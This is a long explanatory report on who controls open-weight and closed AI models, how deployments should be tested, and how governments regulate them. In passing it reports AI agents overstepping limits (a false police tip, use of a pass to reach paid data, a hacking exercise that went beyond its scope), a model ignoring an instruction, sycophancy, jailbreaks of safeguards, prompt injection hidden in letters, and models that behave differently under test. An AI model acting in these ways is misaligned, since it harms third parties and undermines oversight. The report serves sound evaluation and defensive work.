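When a model runs on a private machine, only the user sees the requests, but other people may still notice the results. Banks can spot unusual payments, mail filters can stop phishing, and police can seize a computer. The Chinese operation against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT, but its operators reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days. The most popular of the operation's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views.

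## Who decides when a model changes or disappears?

A host that can ban a scammer can also change the service for everyone else by patching a fault, altering the model's behaviour, retiring a version, excluding users or raising the price. The developer of a closed model has all five powers, though it may share some with licensed hosts. Publishing the weights divides these powers among many people.

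| Power | Closed service | Open weights, rented from a cloud host | Open weights, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a fault | Developer, for everyone at once | Cloud host, if it installs the fix | User |
| Alter behaviour | Developer | Cloud host, through filters, settings and compression | User |
| Retire a version | Developer | Cloud host, but the customer can take the weights elsewhere | User |
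| Exclude users | Developer or host, sometimes on a government's orders | Each cloud host separately | Whoever controls the machine |
| Raise the price | Developer | Cloud host, within limits set by competing hosts | Nobody can charge more for an existing copy, but hardware and electricity may cost more |

A developer can raise a model's price by changing what a subscription includes. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), subscribers to most paid plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July 2026, and after that they needed separate credits. If a cloud host raises the price of an open-weight model, its customers can move to another host. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Moonshot and Alibaba, which develop open models, have sought a share of outside hosts' revenue. The hosts will probably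 pass some of that cost on to their customers.

### A bad update, reversed within days

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. OpenAI later traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

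Two days later, as a quick remedy, the company edited the hidden instructions that ChatGPT adds to each conversation. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Users didn't have to install anything or even know about the problem.

If GPT-4o had been a downloaded model, both the bad update and the fix would have reached only the people who replaced their files. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, it gave hundreds of millions of people a worse version almost at once, then repaired it almost as fast. How well central control works depends on how soon the developer notices a fault, and OpenAI's tests for approving updates did not include one for flattery.

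### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on 7 August 2025, the day it introduced GPT-5. Some users had built their work routines around the older model, and others had come to treat it as a companion. They protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share could mean several hundred thousand people.

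Developers have good reasons to retire models. An old model takes up accelerators and needs its own maintenance and safety checks. Some people also considered GPT-4o dangerous, and families had sued OpenAI over suicides they linked to it. But OpenAI alone decided whether to retire it, and users who wanted to keep it could not save a copy.

A company can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring a retired model back, but this doesn't help a customer whose software stops working in the meantime.

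### What version pinning can and can't fix

A program that requests a model by its general name may get a newer version each time the developer updates the model. Requesting a dated snapshot instead, which is called pinning, lets a company test a new version before switching to it, rather than discovering the differences when its software fails.

The best-known measurements of such differences come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran each answer exactly as it came, so the drop doesn't show that the code itself got worse. But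 a customer's program that ran the answers directly would still have broken.

A customer who had pinned the March version would have avoided both changes for as long as OpenAI offered it. But pinning fixes only the weights, and the host can still change everything around them. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, even though the model versions on offer had not changed. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a different purpose. Anthropic acknowledged that its own tests had not detected the decline users were reporting.

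Cloud hosts of open-weight models can also change what customers get. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) statistically compared answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services differed from the original. The researchers could show this because they had the published weights. Customers of a closed service don't, so to detect a change they have to save old answers and repeat the same questions later.

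Pinning can also preserve a fault. If OpenAI had let customers pin the flattering version of GPT-4o, those who did would have kept getting flattery after everyone else received the repaired version.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the less filtered version of the same model, for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received an export-control directive from the US government.

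The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

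Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, because the government didn't publish the order and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic says officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a broader fear in the administration that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models.

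Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed no ability unique to Fable. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight family. The company argued that if governments recalled models over such findings, developers could release almost nothing new, because nobody can yet build safeguards that resist every trick. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

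Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it made the right comparison. If an open-weight model could write the same code, suspending Fable did little to keep that code from attackers. Officials may have worried more about what else the same trick could get Fable to do, since its underlying model was far better at hacking than the others. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell how serious that danger was.

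Others suspected a political motive. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes critics who thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, about 19 days after it disappeared. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or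 Anthropic broke its commitments.

Fable returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to stop the Amazon technique. It did so in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Within days some users complained that Fable had become worse, according to *Fable's return and fallout*, and the rerouting could explain part of this.

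Fable had been available for only three days before the suspension, so few customers can have depended on it. Losing a model in use for a year would have done much more damage. Even so, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed to check AI users' nationality. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

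Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that any company in any country could run on its own hardware. Lawfare considers this a deliberate response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model long before then, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising of the release.

### Repairing a model that people have already downloaded

Nobody can remotely switch off or repair a copy of GLM-5.2 on a hospital's own server, so a corrected version helps only if the hospital installs it.

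Adapted models make this harder. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba corrects a fault in Qwen, none of them is updated. Each maker would have to repeat their own training on the corrected version, and many have probably lost interest.

Suppose 10,000 organisations run a faulty open model, and each month a fifth of those still using it install the fix. About 2,600 would still have the faulty version after six months, and about 700 after a year. The developer of a closed model could fix it for all 10,000 overnight. But if 8,000 of the organisations rented the open model from five cloud hosts, it could be fixed for all 8,000 once those five hosts decided to update. Slow updates therefore result more from self-hosting than from open weights.

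These figures apply to faults that users want to fix. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software has no reason to install a version that refuses more often.

Other users benefit from being free to ignore updates. A researcher can repeat an experiment five years later with the same weights, and a translation office can keep a model whose style it likes. But they have to keep suitable hardware and software running, since nobody else will maintain the old version.

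A law can stop a company from using a model even if the company has its own copy. RedMonk reports that in late July 2026, White House officials raised the idea of banning American companies from using Chinese models. Such a ban would have left existing copies in place, but a bank would still have stopped using them.

### Who can train, host and run the leading open models?

Supporters often argue that open weights spread power over AI. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that many technology companies signed, says open weights let customers avoid depending on a single provider. NVIDIA sells chips, so it profits when more organisations run their own models, but the argument is sound for a model that people have already downloaded. Customers may still depend on whoever makes the next model.

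Only a few companies train the best open-weight models, and nearly all of them are Chinese. RedMonk names two exceptions among the largest and most capable models of 2026: Nemotron from Nvidia and Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists the leading Chinese models as GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen 3.8, each from a different developer. Other American open models, such as gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, tend to be smaller.

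Two figures give opposite impressions of how much businesses use open-weight models. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many models. According to a report cited by RedMonk, Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of enterprise use there in early 2025 to 63% by mid-2026. But the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Reflection, reports that three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' API use in finished products. Both can be right, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare models and prices. Its figures show that these customers readily switch to open models, but most large American companies still depend on very few suppliers.

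The largest models are also too expensive for most people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The weights alone fill 20 H200 accelerators. Three servers with eight accelerators each would be enough, and would cost 900,000 dollars at an assumed price of 300,000 dollars per server. Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

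Most users of such a model will therefore rent it from a cloud company, and the cloud market is concentrated too. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. That figure covers every kind of cloud computing. Smaller hosts also run open models, so customers still have some choice.

Governments benefit from open weights more than most users do. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch, and four do both. So 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights that someone else chose to publish. Without open weights, many of these governments could not have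 built their own model so cheaply.

Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it will only exchange one dependency for another. Lawfare compares these models to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold abroad two decades ago. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The comparison is only partly fair, because a downloaded model needs no spare parts from its maker and is easier to replace with another company's product than a national telephone network. But once a ministry has trained its staff and adapted its software to one family of models, switching to another takes time and money.

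### If Chinese developers stop publishing weights

Beijing has encouraged open models but has also considered restricting them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged delegates at a conference in Shanghai to support open source, and in the same speech called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring their public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected three tiers: free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

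On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that developers have already published and foreigners' use of Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. New open-source releases would get simplified licensing, though *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licences as automatic. Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

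The draft's leniency towards services makes sense for a government that wants to keep its options open, because a Chinese company can cut off a foreign API customer in minutes but can never retrieve a downloaded file. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the proposal as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times opinion column, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so. The automatic licences support this more relaxed reading for now, but the government could also refuse licences, and foreign users would have no say in the matter.

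Webster gives several reasons why Beijing might leave the releases alone. The releases bring Chinese companies attention, talent and customers, and undercut the prices of American rivals. American export controls limit the companies' supply of chips, so they would struggle to serve the whole world from their own servers. Since Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months, officials may also expect any serious danger to appear in the United States first, in time for them to block a release. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model could change their minds.

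Developers may also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons, without being ordered to. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a service, then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April report that several Chinese labs had begun to withhold the weights of their newest models, and that they would not be able to afford to train expensive models and give them away. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." American companies have changed course too. Meta, once the best-known publisher of open weights, kept its Muse Spark model closed, then promised to open it but had not done so when RedMonk wrote about it.

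If the releases stopped, every existing copy would keep working but slowly fall behind newer models. If the best open model were six months behind the closed frontier when publication ended, and nobody else filled the gap, it would be 30 months behind two years later. A canton that uses it to translate letters might hardly notice, but a security team defending its network against attackers with newer models would be in trouble much sooner.

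Some users could switch to another supplier, as AI Singapore has done, and use their own test questions to check whether the new model is better. Switching will be much easier for organisations that keep their training examples and tests separate from any one model.

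## Why does every deployment need its own tests?

An organisation needs its own tests even if it never changes models, because the weights are only one part of a deployment. A change in the host, settings, instructions, tools, safeguards or users can also change the answers. This applies equally to closed and open-weight models.

### One set of weights, many systems

Compression can produce many versions of one model. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, a download page for compressed versions of Z.ai's model, offers ready-made commands that install a version that stores most weights in roughly two bits instead of sixteen. Anyone who copies a command gets a model called GLM-5.3, but can't assume it will match the scores Z.ai published.

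How often a model succeeds also depends on the information that comes with a task. The hacking test CyberGym gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 its tasks at four levels of detail, with the same agent software throughout. GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most, noze reports.

Developers also choose generous conditions for their own tests. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 describes a CyberGym test with no time limit and the highest reasoning setting, and another test that allowed up to eight hours for some tasks. A help desk that needs an answer in ten seconds will run the model under very different conditions.

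| Part of the deployment | Two possible versions | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Sixteen bits per weight, or about two | Accuracy |
| Instructions | A tested prompt, or one that a colleague wrote in a hurry | Accuracy, format and tone |
| Tools | Reading files, or also editing them | How much damage a mistake can do |
| Filters | Strict, or none | Which requests get an answer |
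| Host | The organisation's own server, or a rented service | Speed, length limits and undisclosed changes |
| Users | Trained staff, or the public | Whether anyone notices a mistake |

### The version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is unusually clear about which system it tested. CAISI, an American institute, downloaded the weights and ran them on its cloud servers at one byte per parameter, half the size of the original, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version. It didn't test Z.ai's service or any other host's, and it warned that those might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. To check that the compression and its setup hadn't made the model perform worse, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results.

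For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. With it, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three sets of competition problems, and every other model in the comparison was within four points of it. If the others' scores had stayed the same, leaving out the prompt would have put GLM-5.2 last on all three sets.

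CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards when it measured ability, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. It switched them on to measure safety, which is how the public gets models such as Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 had no added safeguards in either test, as if a user were hosting it. These choices were sensible, but they mean that a closed model's ability and safety scores describe different systems, and that a customer who rents GLM-5.2 from a host with good filters may be safer than CAISI's results suggest.

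The wording of a task also made a large difference. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that had it build an exploit step by step as an agent. Someone who ran only the 30 requests would have concluded the model was cautious about hacking.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. For an office whose agent reads messages from strangers, this result is more relevant than scores in competition mathematics.

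### Do hosts serve the model they name?

A customer who rents an open-weight model can check whether the host is running the published weights. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question, and one odd answer doesn't prove that the weights are different. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares collections of answers.

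The customer chooses about 25 prompts, then collects around ten answers to each from the published weights and ten from the host. A program compares the answers to each prompt in pairs, position by position, and counts the matching characters. If the host runs the same model, an answer from the host should resemble an answer from the published weights about as much as two answers from the same source resemble each other. In simplified form, the test calculates:

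*difference = matches within the published model's answers + matches within the host's answers − 2 × matches between them*

In an invented example, two answers from the published weights match at 12 positions on average, two from the host match at 16, and one answer from each source match at 11. The difference is 12 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 6, whereas for identical models it would be close to zero. To test whether chance could produce this difference, the program shuffles the answers to each prompt into two random piles and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If only five shuffles give a difference of 6 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the original result.

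In simulations, this test detected a typical alteration, such as compression or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran this test on 31 Llama services from nine companies, and 11 services from five of those companies failed. At the strictness the researchers used, chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average. Perplexity's services failed every test and Amazon's failed five of eight, while Microsoft's, Deepinfra's and Together's passed them all. (Liang co-founded Together, which the paper discloses, and the company didn't see the results before publication.) One Perplexity version of Llama differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

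When Gao and colleagues compared the services on programming problems, differences in wording were only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy. A difference may not be a defect, so a customer who finds one still has to test whether it affects the job.

Two years later, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same method on "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to offer well-known models. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official versions on mathematics and science questions. According to the audit, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A reseller could serve the real model for short questions and a cheaper one for long documents. Comparing the wording of answers also wouldn't reveal most of the differences between hosts in speed, text length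 and error handling.

### Agents that cross a line

Testing gets harder when a model can act as well as write. Irregular, the security company that ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios, told the model in a separate test not to output code from memory. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code word for word and used it to reach the correct answer. Checking only the answers would have missed this violation. Irregular advises organisations to find out how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom.

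The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out filling in forms. On 18 July the model landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip about having seen "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

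A gap in the instructions partly explains that case, but it explains another less well. While working on statistics for an Anthropic researcher, Claude Mythos 5 obtained a digital pass through a state agency's public dashboard, then used it to reach data the agency charges for. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop, and considers the real-world impact minimal. It thinks that stating each task's targets, permitted actions and network limits clearly might have prevented some of the failures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. But vague tasks come up every day in real work, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers.

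GLM-5.3 is open-weight and Claude is closed, and both failed in ways that a test that only checks whether answers are correct would miss. We can't tell from these cases which fails more often, because the published accounts don't include comparable counts of attempts.

Good instructions can also fail because there are too many of them. *OctoBench* (2026) tests coding agents in three kinds of agent software on 217 tasks, with an average of about 33 requirements each. If an agent met each requirement 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 33 on only about half of such tasks.

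Repeating the tests matters too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A tester who ran the exercise only once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual hacking safeguards were off, so customers shouldn't expect the same rate.

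### How many clean results are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time, independently. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%. For 300 trials:

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%*

When a test produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, so an office that handles 5,000 letters a month could have 50 failures a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three failures raise it to about 2.6%.

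The arithmetic works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty letters reworded ten times each make 300 trials, but if the system misreads one version of a letter, it will probably misread the other nine, so the limit is closer to the 10% that 30 trials would give. An overall figure can also hide a higher failure rate in one group. If only 60 of the 300 letters are in Somali and the system handles all 60 correctly, its failure rate in Somali could still be almost 5%.

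A tester also cannot keep retesting a system until it passes. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the office repeats the 300-trial test up to five times, using fresh letters each time, and accepts the first clean result, that chance rises to about 22%.

A strict pass mark also rejects some good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 letters has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. More trials would allow a fairer pass mark, but someone would have to read the extra results.

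### A benefits office with two offers

This example and its figures are invented. A public benefits office receives 5,000 letters a month: 3,500 in English, 750 in Polish, 500 in Arabic and 250 in Somali. The office wants a system that summarises each letter, lists any deadlines and drafts a reply in the writer's language. A caseworker decides the claim and sends the reply. The system can read the case file but can't change it or send anything.

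The office has two offers. The regional computing centre would run an open-weight model, compressed to one byte per parameter, on its own servers. A closed developer would provide a dated version of its model under contract.

Before testing either, the managers define a critical error as giving the wrong deadline, telling someone who qualifies for a benefit that they don't, missing a mention of eviction or violence, or revealing another person's details. Clumsy wording doesn't count. They mark 600 of the office's old replies by the same standard and find six critical errors, or 1%. They decide that the system's uncorrected drafts should be no worse than that, so they need 300 clean letters in each language.

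They randomly pick 300 old letters in each language and remove the names. Each system drafts a reply to each of the 1,200 letters. Two caseworkers who read the language mark each draft without knowing which system wrote it.

Someone outside the project also writes 300 hostile letters. Some contain white-on-white text instructing the system to state that the claim has been approved, or to copy details from a neighbour's file. This person keeps adjusting the attacks to each system, as a fraudster would.

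The managers write down the pass marks before they see any results:

| Test | Letters | Pass mark | Self-hosted model | Closed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical errors, English | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical errors, Polish | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical errors, Arabic | 300 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Critical errors, Somali | 300 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Hidden instructions obeyed | 300 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary letters blocked or refused | 1,200 | Each reaches a caseworker the same day | 1, passed | 31, passed |

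Neither system is good enough in Somali, so the office keeps using human translators for those letters. At the rate in the test, the self-hosted model would have made a critical error in about 90 Somali drafts a year.

The computing centre adds a step that removes invisible text, and the self-hosted model then processes 300 new hostile letters without obeying any of them. It still fails in Arabic, where it makes two errors and the closed service makes none. This is weak evidence that the closed service is better in Arabic, because two equally good systems would produce the same split fairly often. But the managers have to show that a system meets their mark, and only the closed service does. Raising the limit to two errors after seeing the results would make the mark meaningless.

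The closed service's filters blocked 31 ordinary letters, mostly ones that described domestic violence. The people who wrote those may need help most urgently, so a blocked letter shouldn't delay it. The service passed because all 31 letters reached a caseworker the same day, but the office has to budget for that extra work.

The caseworkers need a test too, because the arrangement depends on them catching mistakes. The managers plant critical errors in 50 drafts and mix them with 150 good ones. They had set a pass mark of 45 errors caught, but the caseworkers catch 38. The managers then change the screen to show each deadline next to the sentence it came from and repeat the test with new drafts. This time the caseworkers catch 46.

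Even with clean tests, the system could make critical errors in up to 1% of drafts. At that rate, if the caseworkers caught nine out of ten, about five a month would still reach claimants in the three approved languages. The caseworkers may also become less careful after months of good drafts. The managers therefore plan to repeat the exercise with planted errors twice a year.

The office chooses the closed service for English, Polish and Arabic after its lawyers approve the limits on what the host may keep. If the lawyers had refused, the office could have used the self-hosted model for English and Polish. An office with no Arabic letters might have preferred the self-hosted model anyway, to keep claimants' health details in the building.

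### The trial and the log

For the first month, the system drafts replies that nobody sees until the caseworkers have written their own. This doesn't harm claimants, and it shows whether current letters are harder than the old ones. One team then uses the system for two months, on 500 letters a month, and a second caseworker rereads 300 randomly chosen replies. The managers have decided in advance to stop the trial if the system reveals another person's details or if two critical errors reach claimants.

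For each letter, the log records the draft, the caseworker's changes, the model version, the instructions and any documents the system used. Without these details, the office could find out that a claimant got the wrong deadline but not which part of the system to fix. The log contains private information, so only a few people can read it and the office deletes old entries on a fixed date.

Somebody also has to read it. Anthropic discovered the false murder tip on 28 September, more than two months after Claude had sent it. Philadelphia's police called the delay "unacceptable". Searching with software isn't always enough. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported break-ins that the company had found by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later reported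 a fourth case, among records the search had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A benefits office can't run a search that large, but it can read 100 randomly chosen cases a month and print a telephone number on every letter for people who think the letter is wrong.

### When to test again

The office lists the changes that require new tests, and makes the size of the test depend on the change:

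| Change | New test |
|---|---|
| New model version, more compression or any fine-tuning | Everything |
| New host, server software or filter | A sample in every language, and the hostile letters |
| New instructions | A sample in every language |
| New benefit rules | Letters about those rules, with new correct answers |
| Permission to edit files or send replies | Everything, starting with the hostile letters |
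| A new language or group of users | 300 letters from that group, and another test of the caseworkers |
| A critical error that reaches a claimant | Similar letters, then whatever the cause affects |

Fine-tuning is on the list because even harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. Letting the model send replies itself deserves the most caution, because it would remove the caseworker who catches nine out of ten errors.

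A host may also change something without telling anyone. To catch this, the office can send the same 25 prompts every week and compare the answers with saved ones, using Gao and colleagues' method. Their audits cost less than a dollar each. If each weekly test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 41%, so the office should run a second check after any alarm before switching the system off.

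### The case against so much testing

Testing is expensive, mainly because people have to read the results. In the example, two caseworkers spend five minutes each on 2,400 drafts, which takes 400 hours. At 40 euros an hour, this costs 16,000 euros, or about 27 cents for each of the 60,000 letters the office receives in a year. That is a reasonable price when a wrong deadline can make a family lose its rent money. It would not be worth it for a club that uses a model to polish its newsletter, because one careful reader can catch the mistakes. Benefits offices could share the cost of writing test letters, but each would still have to test its own instructions, staff and local rules.

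A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In the four break-ins that Anthropic examined, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model may take risks it would otherwise avoid if it infers that nothing is real, and it may hide a bad habit if it infers that someone is watching. The office can make tests harder to recognise by using real letters in the normal format and sending them through the normal system. It can also compare the test with real use. If 300 test drafts contain no critical errors and 300 drafts from daily work contain six, the difference is unlikely to be luck, because if the true rates were the same, all six would fall in the daily work only about one time in 64.

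This comparison can't reveal a behaviour that appears once in a million letters. For the office's most common worries, such as a misread date or a bad translation from Somali, it probably matters less whether the model recognises a test, because a model that can't read a letter properly won't read it better when it knows it is being tested. Recognition matters more for an agent with wide powers, which is a good reason to limit what the agent can do regardless of its test results.

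Suppliers' test results are useful for deciding which models to try, but suppliers choose the tests and the settings. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems that models may have seen in training, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by only 12 points.

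However honest and thorough the supplier is, it has never seen the office's letters, and neither has CAISI. A government institute can find out that GLM-5.2 resists 31 known hijacking attacks, but only the office can find out that its own caseworkers miss 12 of 50 planted errors.

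## What rules have governments chosen or been urged to adopt?

A benefits office can test its own system, but it can't control which models companies publish or sell. Governments can control this through rules, and each rule must specify a trigger, the fact that makes a duty apply.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The EU exempts some freely licensed models from paperwork | A free licence doesn't make a model less dangerous |
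| Capability | The EU adds duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing | Computing is only a rough guide to ability |
| Form of release | The American review framework covers only closed models | An equally capable open model escapes review |
| Use | The EU bans AI systems that undress people without consent | Authorities rarely see private use |
| Nationality | The American order of June 2026 barred foreigners from Fable 5 | Hosts can't easily check nationality, and downloaded files cross borders |

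### The EU's exemptions for open models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Releasing a model for download counts as offering it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

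| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical records for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
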